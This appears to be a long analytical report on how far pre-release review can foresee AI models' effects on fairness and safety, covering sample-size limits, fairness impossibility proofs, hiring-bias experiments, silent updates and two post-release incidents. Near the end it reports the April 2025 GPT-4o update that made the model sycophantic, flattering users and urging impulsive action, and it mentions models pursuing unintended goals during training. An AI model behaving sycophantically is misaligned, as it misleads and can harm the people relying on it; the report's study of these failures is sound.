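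Checking combinations of traits multiplies the number of cases needed. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, which at 8,200 cases each require 328,000 cases. Recording whether each person has a disability doubles that to 656,000. These totals assume the reviewer can recruit equal numbers from every combination. If the reviewer has to sample the general population and the rarest combination makes up 0.5% of it, finding 8,200 people with that combination requires a sample of about 1.6 million. Comparing one reference combination with each of the other 39 at the 5% level also produces about two false alarms on average, and a stricter threshold would need still larger samples.

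With very few cases, even a large difference can be inconclusive. If an employer rejects half of all applicants, three out of three applicants from one group would be rejected by chance one time in eight. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) describes how to calculate how extreme a group's results must be, given its size, to count as evidence. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) simulated groups of different sizes with the same gap of 0.15. Its test confirmed the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had five cases and in about 95% when it had 120. When the test can't confirm a gap, the paper recommends reporting it as unresolved and collecting more data or pooling similar groups.

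Auditors do not always distinguish between finding no disparity and there being none. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an auditing procedure on synthetic patient data and point out that a clean result looks the same whether there is no disparity, the auditor examined the wrong variables, or the group was too small to reveal one.

Reviewers can avoid part of this problem by inventing cases. A paired test can use thousands of made-up CVs with names from a small minority, and because each pair shares the same CV, much of the random variation cancels out. The sample-size problem is worst for questions about real outcomes, such as whether a diagnosis was right. For those, use after release supplies more cases. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which reports to a US incident database helped uncover. Males aged 12 to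 17 were most affected, and the discovery led to a warning and a changed dosage recommendation for them. But monitoring doesn't remove the limit altogether, because a community of 3,000 people cannot supply 8,200 separate patients.

### Conflicting definitions of fairness

Some of the obstacles are mathematical. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, it had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied, also correctly, that about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend, and argued that the rating therefore meant the same for both.

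Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that such conflicts are almost unavoidable. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration: among the people in each group to whom the tool assigns a 30% risk, 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend receive the same average score in both groups.
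- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend receive the same average score in both groups.

A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have the same base rate (here, the share of people who reoffend). It can come close to all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof doesn't depend on how the tool works, and it also applies to human judges.

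Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives a simpler version for tools that give a yes-or-no answer. Let p be a group's base rate and PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. Then

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

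If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In the following invented example, 80% of flagged people in each group reoffend, and the tool flags 80% of each group's reoffenders.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 100 | 40 |
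| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as such a person in the other group. The designers could remove this difference by flagging fewer people in group A, but the tool would then miss more of that group's reoffenders, or a flag would indicate a different chance of reoffending in each group. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. At those rates, a tool with equal PPV and equal FNR for both groups would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

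These proofs show that no tool can meet every criterion, before or after release, and more testing cannot change that. But a reviewer can still predict which criterion a tool will fail and, if the base rates are known, calculate the gap. This is harder for a general model because base rates vary from place to place and someone has to choose which criterion matters most in each place. The proofs also don't apply to much of what language models do, such as drafting a letter, because these tasks involve no risk score and no later outcome to compare it with.

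### Whether anyone can certify a general model as fair

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) make the broader argument that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model is fair, even on a single nontrivial measure.

They first consider hiding sensitive traits from the model, as a lender might delete the column for sex from its data. Text has no such column to delete, and models can guess an author's age, location and gender from ordinary writing. Deleting every clue would also damage the text. For example, a sentence about how growing up in Portugal helped Alice on a trip to South America makes little sense without the country.

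Anthis and colleagues next consider fairness measures that compare groups, which need a defined population, such as the loan applicants in one region. They cite a 2021 proof by Lechner and colleagues that no nontrivial model can be fair for every population to which someone might apply it. People can avoid this problem with a narrow tool by using it on only one population, but a general model has no single population.

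Different tasks also call for different treatment of the same trait. A lender should usually ignore an applicant's sex, while a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant. Training a model to ignore such information in lending could make it worse at medical tasks. Evidence that bias tests transfer poorly between settings fits this part of the argument.

This view is weaker for models that follow instructions well, because such a model can ignore sex when assessing a loan application and consider it when answering a medical question. Anthis and colleagues allow for this, suggesting that models may eventually follow a general instruction to apply whichever standard of fairness suits the context. They cite experiments in which simply telling models to avoid harmful outputs gave good results on tests of bias. They also warn that a model that enforces fairness may repeat its own blind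 spots.

Despite the title, the paper contains no impossibility theorem of its own. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge in the limitations section that their claims "were not developed mathematically", that a new definition of fairness might avoid the problems, and that researchers have yet to measure how far models can partly satisfy existing definitions. Foreseeing a model's effects also doesn't require guaranteeing that it will be fair everywhere. A reviewer who correctly predicted that a model would be fair in nine settings and unfair in a tenth would have foreseen its effects well. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend tests for particular contexts, and ask companies to share information on how people actually use their models.

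### Fair parts and unfair wholes

A system may be unfair even when a component of it is fair by itself. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, illustrate this with two advertisers, one of jobs and one of household goods, competing for one space on a web page. The paper's definition of fairness requires each advertiser to treat people alike if they are alike in the respect that matters for its product.

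Suppose that Ana and Ben are equally qualified, and the job advertiser bids for each of them 80% of the time. Ana buys more household goods, so the second advertiser bids for her 60% of the time and for Ben 20%. Both advertisers are fair by the definition. If the household-goods advertiser always pays more, the job advertisement appears only when its rival doesn't bid:

Ana: (1 − 0.6) × 0.8 = 0.32
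Ben: (1 − 0.2) × 0.8 = 0.64

Ben sees the job advertisement twice as often, although neither advertiser treated the two unfairly. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks with nontrivial standards of similarity, some fair components become unfair when they compete in this way, whatever rule settles the competition. Unfair components can also make a fair whole. Testing one component is therefore not enough to establish whether the whole system is fair.

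They also propose a repair in which the web page first picks one of the two advertisers at random, regardless of who the visitor is, and lets only that advertiser bid. If it picks each advertiser half the time, Ana and Ben each have a 0.4 probability of seeing the job advertisement. The drawback is that the space sometimes stays empty when the other advertiser would have paid for it.

One of their results does show that something is impossible for a company that selects a group of people from candidates who arrive one at a time. If the company knows how many candidates there will be, it can guarantee fairness in their sense, even when someone hostile chooses the order. No method can guarantee this when the number is unknown.

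Composition limits what a language model's provider can learn by testing the model alone. For example, the model may summarize each CV fairly, but the summaries may feed into a ranking program that the provider has never seen. Whoever assembles the system can test all of it before using it on applicants, so most of this difficulty comes from who does the review and when. The difficulty is greater for the provider when customers add components after release, because the combined system does not exist when the provider does its review.

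### How people and institutions adapt

Releasing a model also changes how people behave. Staff may stop checking its work once it has been right for a month, and job applicants may rewrite their CVs to suit it. Stein and Dunlop think competition may push companies that use AI to lower their safety standards. Weidinger and colleagues expect new risks from people's long relationships with chatbots, which can develop in unexpected ways.

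The argument from people's reactions comes closest to supporting the strong form of this view. Nobody has reacted to the new model at the time of the review, so even full access to it can't give the reviewer direct evidence of how people will react. A forecast can even prove wrong because it was published, for instance if a warning that lawyers will trust a model too much makes them more careful. Still, a reviewer can learn from how people reacted to earlier models. Small updates probably change people's habits little, and the uncertainty grows with the size of the change.

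Staged release is a partial remedy. The company first offers the model to a small number of users and widens access if the results are good, much as drug developers move from small trials to larger ones. The company can see how real people react to the real system, and few of them are affected if something goes wrong. However, Jones and colleagues note that data from a beta test (a trial with early users) cannot account for changes over time. The early users may be more expert than later ones, and a hospital may take a year to reorganise its work around a new tool. Staged release also partly supports the critics' view, because its evidence comes from use and not from review before release.

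Reviewers can also try to predict reactions before release. In a structured foresight exercise, people who know a setting work through who would use the model there, which checks might lapse and who would suffer from its errors, and write down what they expect. Threat modelling, which comes from computer security, focuses on how a system could fail or how someone could attack it. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that threat modelling is harder for general models, and that users still get round safeguards, which shows how much developers fail to anticipate. The institute also discusses a proposal to test forecasters by asking them to predict how a model's results will carry over to new conditions and scoring their answers. It doubts that developers would do well, because safety depends partly on users and conditions that tests of a model leave out. The scores would at least show which effects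 people can foresee.

### Dangers that come before release

Evidence from use comes too late to prevent harms that occur before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, lists three such dangers. Thieves may steal a powerful model from the company's computers, employees may misuse it, and the model may pursue unintended goals during training or internal work. A review just before public release also comes too late to prevent these. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test, was a harm of this general kind.

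METR still thinks testing before release is likely to be necessary, and wants companies to start earlier. It recommends that they forecast a model's capabilities before training it and, at a minimum, test for dangerous capabilities before many employees use it. It also recommends stronger security and more disclosure about unreleased models.

This makes it riskier to wait for evidence. A company that finds its chatbot gives worse advice to one group can correct the fault, but the people who received the advice have already been harmed. The company can withdraw a public model to stop outsiders from misusing it, but that does not stop someone who has stolen a copy.

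## The view that each application must be tested where it is used

A company that builds a model into a product can gather some evidence about its use by testing the whole product before it reaches a customer, patient or job applicant. Supporters of the third view consider this the most important review because they think safety and fairness are properties of a configured system, meaning a model together with its instructions, the data it receives, the form of its answers and the rule that turns an answer into a decision.

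Anthis and colleagues argued that training away bias for one purpose can make a model worse at another. Raman and colleagues add that a model trained never to produce racist language may be useless for finding racially restrictive covenants, the clauses in old US property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning or occupying a house. They want providers to study how training choices affect later bias and to disclose which companies use their models. Deployers would do most of the testing, using the provider's general results to judge where problems are likely.

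The people who act on a model's output are also part of the system. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 participants screened résumés with a simulated AI that favoured some races. Even when the AI was moderately biased, participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. An employer therefore cannot assume that a human reviewer will correct a biased model, and needs to test the two together.

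An audit of a hiring process found a problem that no test of the software alone would have revealed. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) covers about 497,000 entries from 2017 to 2022 at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that used another company's software to search for and shortlist candidates. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's labour force, but none appeared in the agency's pipeline. A paired test of the ranking would have missed this because there were no older candidates to rank. The data predate ChatGPT, but testing a language model alone would miss the same problem if the model were used in this process.

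### How realistic details brought bias back

Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove racial and gender bias from its hiring decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this finding in conditions closer to real hiring. They took real résumés from information technology, changed only the names and pronouns, and asked a model whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement of principles. They measured bias as the difference between two groups' interview rates.

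With a bare prompt, the racial gap was below two percentage points in all four open-weight models (models whose internal numbers anyone can download). Karvonen and Marks then added to the prompt the employer's name, the location and text from its public careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, even though the instructions against bias stayed the same. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points.

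Small changes interacted in ways that would be hard to predict. When the prompts for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash included information about Meta and allowed only a yes or no answer, the racial gaps were 6–9 points. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer removed the gaps, and adding the top-10% rule brought them back. An employer that had tested only the version with reasoning would have passed it, and could then have reintroduced the bias by becoming more selective.

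The direction was more predictable, since every gap that appeared favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the passages about diversity on Meta's careers page were the cause, but deleting them made little difference. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed. None of the model's explanations mentioned race or gender, so reading them would not have helped a recruiter detect the bias.

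These results are good evidence that a test without context can mislead an employer. They are weaker evidence that only the employer could have found the problem, because the careers pages were public and a provider could have included them in its own tests. The experiment also fell short of real hiring, since most prompts had no detailed job description and the comparisons covered only two races and two genders.

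### Correcting the model from the inside

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the information that the model was using. As a model reads, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. They ran the model on invented decision scenarios, averaged the activations for each of two groups, and subtracted one average from the other. After scaling, the difference gives a direction u along which the model distinguishes the groups. The correction then moves every activation v to the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction:

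v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

If texts about Black candidates average 4 along this direction and texts about White candidates average 2, the correction sets every candidate's value to the midpoint, 3, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers did this for race and gender at every layer of the four open-weight models.

The repair typically left a gap of under one point, and always under 2.5, even though the directions came from invented scenarios and the tests used real résumés. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group. This counts somewhat against the third view. The repair carried over from a simple setting to a realistic one, although the bias tests did not, so a provider might be able to fix some faults once for many deployers.

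The correction has drawbacks. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. In the realistic setting, it raised Gemma-3 12B's average acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67%, which would have given an employer a quarter more people to interview. An employer that uses a commercial model through an API also cannot edit the model's activations and would need the provider to do it.

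Karvonen and Marks looked for warning signs in models that had passed the bare test. Models in which more features related to race or gender influenced the decision seemed to develop larger gaps later. But they studied only a few models, and the same approach did not consistently predict which instructions against bias would fail.

### Whether low bias in one domain predicts low bias in another

*Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that contrived "trick tests" were no better than chance at identifying which model of the time was least biased in more realistic writing tasks. A buyer therefore could not rely on a general bias test score to choose among those models.

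In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) compared eight models across nine domains, including medicine, law, hiring and education. They used 12 datasets and scored each result from 0 to 1, with higher scores being fairer. They conclude that low bias in one domain does not predict low bias in another. The scores varied widely, as four of the models show.

| Dataset | Claude 4 | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 3B |
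|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Medical questions with misleading cues | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Mental health, social media posts | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Mental health, text messages | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Hiring | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Human rights cases | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.78 |

Some of the largest differences are between two tests in the same domain. GPT-4.1 scored 0.10 on one mental health dataset and 0.65 on the other, and DeepSeek V3 scored 0.62 and 0.08 on the two medical ones. The datasets don't all measure the same thing. The medical questions with misleading cues test for reasoning errors that doctors also make, such as following a suggested answer, and don't compare groups of patients. Llama 3B scored 0.20 partly because Mekky and colleagues counted its more than 6,200 refusals to answer as unfair.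 The study therefore can't separate the effect of changing the domain from that of changing the test.

The published scores also show some patterns. Across the eight models, scores on the medical exam questions and on hiring, which both compare gender and ethnic groups, correlate at about 0.78. Without three small Llama models, the correlation falls to about 0.2. Scores on the medical exam questions and the human rights cases correlate at about −0.84. The Llama models did poorly on the human rights cases for every group, which left little room for differences between groups, so a buyer who looked only at the fairness score would have chosen the models that were worst at the task.

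A bias test may also need different questions for each task. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a search for factors that influence a model's decisions without appearing in its explanations. English proficiency affected both loan and hiring decisions, but the models' explanations mentioned it only for hiring. An auditor who reused a list of hidden biases from hiring would therefore have missed it in loan decisions.

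### How much depends on the way the question is put

Even within one benchmark, the form of the question can change the result. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on two fairness benchmarks, using 22 question formats and running each format five times. They listed the answer options in 11 ways, for instance with letters, with numbers or not at all, and asked for the reasons either before or after the answer. For a typical model and category of question, the format accounted for 55–61% of the variance in scores on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, and for 85–90% on the other benchmark.

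These shares make the effect of format sound larger than it is, because the only other source of variation in each comparison was randomness between repeated runs. With 22 formats and five runs of each, the format would appear to explain about 19% of the variance even if it had no effect. One model's bias score on questions about physical appearance ranged from 0.122 to −0.002, on a scale from −1 to 1. Tang and colleagues describe this as a 57-fold change and a reversal of direction, but −0.002 is practically zero. Still, a buyer would think the model somewhat biased from the first score and fair from the second. Some models moved from one end of a ranking to the other.

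Tang and colleagues propose watching how models behave in conversation instead. Two copies of a model discuss a benchmark question, and one of them has an assigned identity, such as a Black physician. When the copies disagree, the researchers record how often one adopts the other's answer in the next round. If a copy without an identity switches in 30% of disagreements and the "Black physician" copy switches in 25%, the identity has reduced switching by five percentage points.

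About 8 million such conversations, using eight models and questions from three benchmarks, showed a few stable patterns. In ten of 48 combinations of model and identity, the identity had a significant effect on all three benchmarks, always making the model less likely to give way. GLM 4.7 Flash gave way more readily when its partner was identified as Black than as White.

The conversations took place between models, so they are not evidence about real users. Tang and colleagues also used only one question format, so it is unknown whether the patterns would hold under the format changes that altered the benchmark scores. And an employer can learn little about how a model treats Black applicants from how strongly it resists changing its position while playing a Black physician.

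Chance accounts for part of the apparent sensitivity to wording. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) had eight models choose between answers about 200 stereotypes. Their choices were unstable in 10.5% of cases across three equivalent wordings, but also in 6.3% across three identical requests. The paper also found that, for a fixed number of requests, using a single template gave an average error of 10.6 points against a reference score covering 18 conditions, while spreading the requests at random over many templates reduced the error to 1.9. A provider can therefore estimate a model's average bias fairly well by testing many templates, but a deployer needs to know the bias under its own template, which may be far from that average.

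### Rating people one at a time or side by side

The form of the decision might reverse a bias. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models invented requests for financial help. The models slightly favoured ethnic minorities when they rated requests one at a time, but ranked some minorities lower when they compared requests side by side. When they divided $10,000 among requests that differed only in the name, they mostly split it equally, and the average racial gap was $36. The gap rose to $121 when the requests also told different stories, which made the test less obvious.

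Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using five current models and 40,726 requests. They did not find it. None of their 36 planned tests showed a difference between groups after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In hiring, their data rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one Lukk reported, but the lending and triage rankings were too imprecise to rule one out.

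Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that an audit certifies only "the interface and wording it tests", but some of their own results suggest that its findings can apply more widely. Neither rewording the instructions nor having the models return decisions as software commands measurably changed how the models treated different groups in hiring, so for these models the finding of no bias carried over between formats. However, the prompts were short and contained no company information, so the study does not show whether the details that Karvonen and Marks added would still lead to bias.

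### A hiring test with six kinds of decision

The order of the candidates did affect Vohra and Ravikiran's models, which ranked a candidate 0.11 places higher on average when it was listed first. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found a much stronger effect in the opposite direction.

The researchers began with 14 jobs in India, in fields from software to surgery, and had GPT-5.6 write a résumé for each with exactly the required qualifications. For each job, they picked three required qualifications to remove and three preferred ones to add. Removing one or more of the first three produced seven new versions, and adding one or more of the other three produced another seven. With the original, that made 15 versions per job and 210 résumés in all. Because the researchers knew which of two versions was stronger, they could test a model's accuracy as well as its consistency.

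Four open-weight models judged the résumés in six ways: a decision to shortlist or reject, a category from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a comparison of two résumés and a ranking of four. The models picked the stronger of two résumés much more often when it came second; Nemotron-3-Ultra did so 58% more often. Two models chose the weaker résumé more than half the time when the stronger one came first. An employer can reduce this problem by running each comparison in both orders, but only if the employer knows to look for the problem.

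The scores from 0 to 100 responded best to changes in qualifications, but the same score could mean different things in different models. Roy and colleagues found that the cutoff that best matched each model's own shortlisting decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. MiniMax-M3 gave the original résumé for a software engineer an average score of 72 and shortlisted it every time. An employer that switched from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to MiniMax-M3 and kept the cutoff of 73 would have rejected that applicant, who had every required qualification.

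Roy and colleagues found no significant difference in scores or shortlisting between résumés with surnames from India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups with constitutional protection, and those with other Indian surnames. A parallel test with US surnames also found little or no bias. Some individual pairs differed sharply, such as scores of 55 and 78 for the same résumé under two surnames, but the researchers picked these out afterwards, and the differences went both ways. In this study, a local test would have been most useful for catching ordinary faults that make a decision arbitrary for everyone.

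### Testing each update before adopting it

A deployer's test results apply only to the version of the model it tested. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) report in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* that even the direction of hiring bias has reversed between generations of models. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that deployers test each update as they would a new version of any other software they depend on, and reject it if it fails.

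The deployer first writes down what the model must do, with a threshold for each requirement. It then builds a fixed set of tests, grouped by the kind of damage a failure would cause, and runs each test several times on the new version. A gate compares each group's results with that group's threshold, so a better average cannot hide a serious decline in one area. For a coding assistant, the gate might require that more than 95% of database programs pass their tests, that all structured output has the right format, and that no program fails a security check. If a group falls short, the deployer keeps the old version or changes the model's instructions and tests again. An employer could add test groups for paired résumés and for comparisons in reversed order.

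Setting the thresholds is hard because a model's answers vary. Suppose a group has 25 independent tests and the gate requires a pass rate above 95%, which allows at most one failure. A model with a true pass rate of 97% should pass, but the gate would block it about 17% of the time. A model with a true rate of 90% would get through about 27% of the time. With 500 tests, the gate would block the 97% model about 1% of the time and almost never admit the 90% model.

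Chishti and colleagues tried their method by hand with 25 prompts and seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Database and login code stayed fairly stable between versions, but structured output often changed. One model wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python. One database program passed every test one day and failed a test the next day, under the same model name. Chishti and colleagues suspect the provider made a change without announcing it, but with so few runs, chance could also explain the difference.

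### What deployers lack

A gate works only if the deployer can choose when to adopt an update. Chishti and colleagues note that providers rarely give customers enough information about versions to tell what has changed, and they make some changes without announcing them. The deployer may then find a fault only after the new version is already being used to make decisions.

The cost of testing is often a smaller obstacle. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) is a freely available test of hiring, lending and triage decisions that costs less than ten dollars per model to run. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes a way to use fewer requests by choosing each one based on the earlier answers. The method reached an accurate estimate sooner than ordinary sampling, although its results were erratic for the first 100 or so requests when the auditor's stand-in model differed from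 the model under test.

The number of résumés that a paired test needs depends on how often the name changes the decision. Let b be the share of résumés that the model accepts only under the first name, c the share that it accepts only under the second, and d the difference between them. At the 5% significance level, the number of résumés needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c − d²) / d².

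If b is 7.5% and c is 2.5%, the gap is five points and the employer needs about 306 résumés. If b is 5.5% and c is 4.5%, the gap is one point and the number rises to about 7,800. A small firm could therefore check for gaps as large as those in Karvonen and Marks's experiments, but would probably miss a small one.

Interpreting the results takes skill that many firms don't have, and even specialists make mistakes. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues compared the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups' scores with the difference between two runs of the same request. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took for substantial bias, but six random numbers will usually be more spread out than two. If the numbers follow a bell curve, the expected spread is 2.53 standard deviations for six and 1.13 for two, so the ratio would be 2.25 even without bias. After correcting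 the method and collecting more data, they found only a small effect in some hiring tests, in which names typical of white men scored lowest.

Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a different mistake. When they reworded their instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than White applicants. But the two groups in that part of the study had received different applications, and once the researchers accounted for this, the difference shrank to 0.01. A personnel manager without statistical training might have dropped a sound model, or made the opposite error and kept a biased one.

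Paired tests also miss cases where a neutral rule produces unequal results. A deployer can find these only if it knows which groups its real applicants or customers belong to, and many deployers don't collect this information. Raman and colleagues want deployers to gather more of it, but warn that recording who is a noncitizen or gay can expose those people to surveillance. They suggest collecting as little as possible and keeping the records apart from the rest of the business.

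### People and effects that no deployer's test covers

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to accept a job offer is using the model directly, not through a hospital or employer. The provider is then also the deployer, so the duty to test falls on a company that has little idea what the next user will ask. The same is true when a manager pastes five résumés into a personal account, since the employer may not know that a model is being used in hiring. For such uses, the third view still leaves the provider with the problem of testing a general model.

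Other effects appear only when many deployers use the same model. Suppose ten employers each use a screening system that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the systems' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same qualified person is one in ten billion. If all ten employers use one model that makes the same errors everywhere, the chance is one in ten. Each employer sees a 10% error rate in both cases, so it cannot determine by testing its own system whether the others reject the same applicants.

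Raman and colleagues warn that one model's faults could exclude the same person from jobs, schools and housing. The evidence for local testing also bears on how likely this is. If small differences in instructions and company details change a model's errors, then ten employers using it will probably not all reject the same people. If the errors persist across settings, the exclusion is more serious, but a provider is more likely to find it with a central test. To measure the overlap in rejections, an outsider would have to know which deployers use which model and compare their decisions on the same applicants. This is one reason Raman and colleagues want providers to disclose their customers.

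## Whether a released model stays the same: changes made by its provider

Providers often change a model or the software around it after release. In GPT-4o's first year in ChatGPT, OpenAI made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found from DeepSeek's release notes that the company used the name deepseek-chat for ten successive releases in nineteen months. A provider can test a new model before releasing it, but may not think to repeat the tests after changing a default setting.

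### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known early evidence comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same eight kinds of task. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. An online judge accepted 52% of the March GPT-4's unedited programs, but only 10% of the June version's.

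Much of the apparent decline in coding came from a change of format. The June version put extra marks around its code, which made the file invalid. Once the researchers stripped out everything that wasn't code, 70% of its programs passed, compared with 52% for the March version. The June version was therefore better for someone copying code out of a chat window, but most of its output would have failed for a company that fed it straight into other software.

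*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the study's first version, also criticised the result for prime numbers, because all 500 of the original test numbers were prime. On 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite", so the update seemed to have changed the model's usual guess more than its ability to identify primes. Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers, and the fall from 84% to 51% comes from that revised test. The two results probably differ because the critics used only composites with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites. Most composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and the March version could apparently recognise many of these easier ones.

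In the study, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June. When the researchers ran the same version twice, only 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so most of the change between versions was not due to chance. Average scores understated some changes. GPT-4's accuracy on a medical exam fell by about four percentage points, but 12% of its answers changed, because the new version corrected some old errors and made new ones.

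### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback from users, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The updated model flattered people and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

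The update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable test results over these impressions. It began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap and on Monday, April 28, began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day.

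The review failed at several stages. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had discussed it as a risk of GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems. The A/B test was a poor substitute because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had just become a reward signal. Training had pushed the model towards answers that earn approval, so a test of approval was likely to favour it. The expert testers did notice a problem, but the company gave their unease too little weight against the quantitative results.

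OpenAI's sycophantic update is good evidence for the weak form of the view that review cannot foresee a model's effects, because a careful company with several kinds of test missed a fault that its users found in days. It doesn't support the strong form. OpenAI knew about the risk, and the fault appeared in ordinary conversations, so replaying past conversations with a grader for sycophancy would probably have revealed it. OpenAI later added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also admitted that it hadn't announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had to work out for themselves that the model had changed.

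### Claude Code in March and April 2026

A product can decline in quality while the model inside it stays the same. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its work had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Answers seemed less intelligent |
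| Fault in caching | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Prompt limiting length | April 16 to April 20 | Worse code |

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how long the model thinks before it acts. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly weaker results much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default and explained the change inside the product. It reversed the change after users said they would rather wait for better results.

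The caching change was a mistake. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to save money and time. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. The model still had a record of what it had done to the user's files, but less and less of its reasoning for doing it.

The last change added an instruction to the system prompt to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and found no decline. During the later investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with this instruction included.

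None of this changed the models' weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training, and companies that called the same models through the API were unaffected. No review of Opus 4.6 before its release in February could have revealed a fault that engineers added to the surrounding software in late March. A review of the software change could have revealed it, but the faulty caching code passed Anthropic's human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test.

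Anthropic's staff used Claude Code themselves, but at first neither their use nor the company's evaluations reproduced the problems that users reported. The changes affected different users at different times, which made the decline look general and inconsistent. The caching fault occurred only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers get. It also promised to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and to gradually introduce any change that might reduce the model's intelligence.

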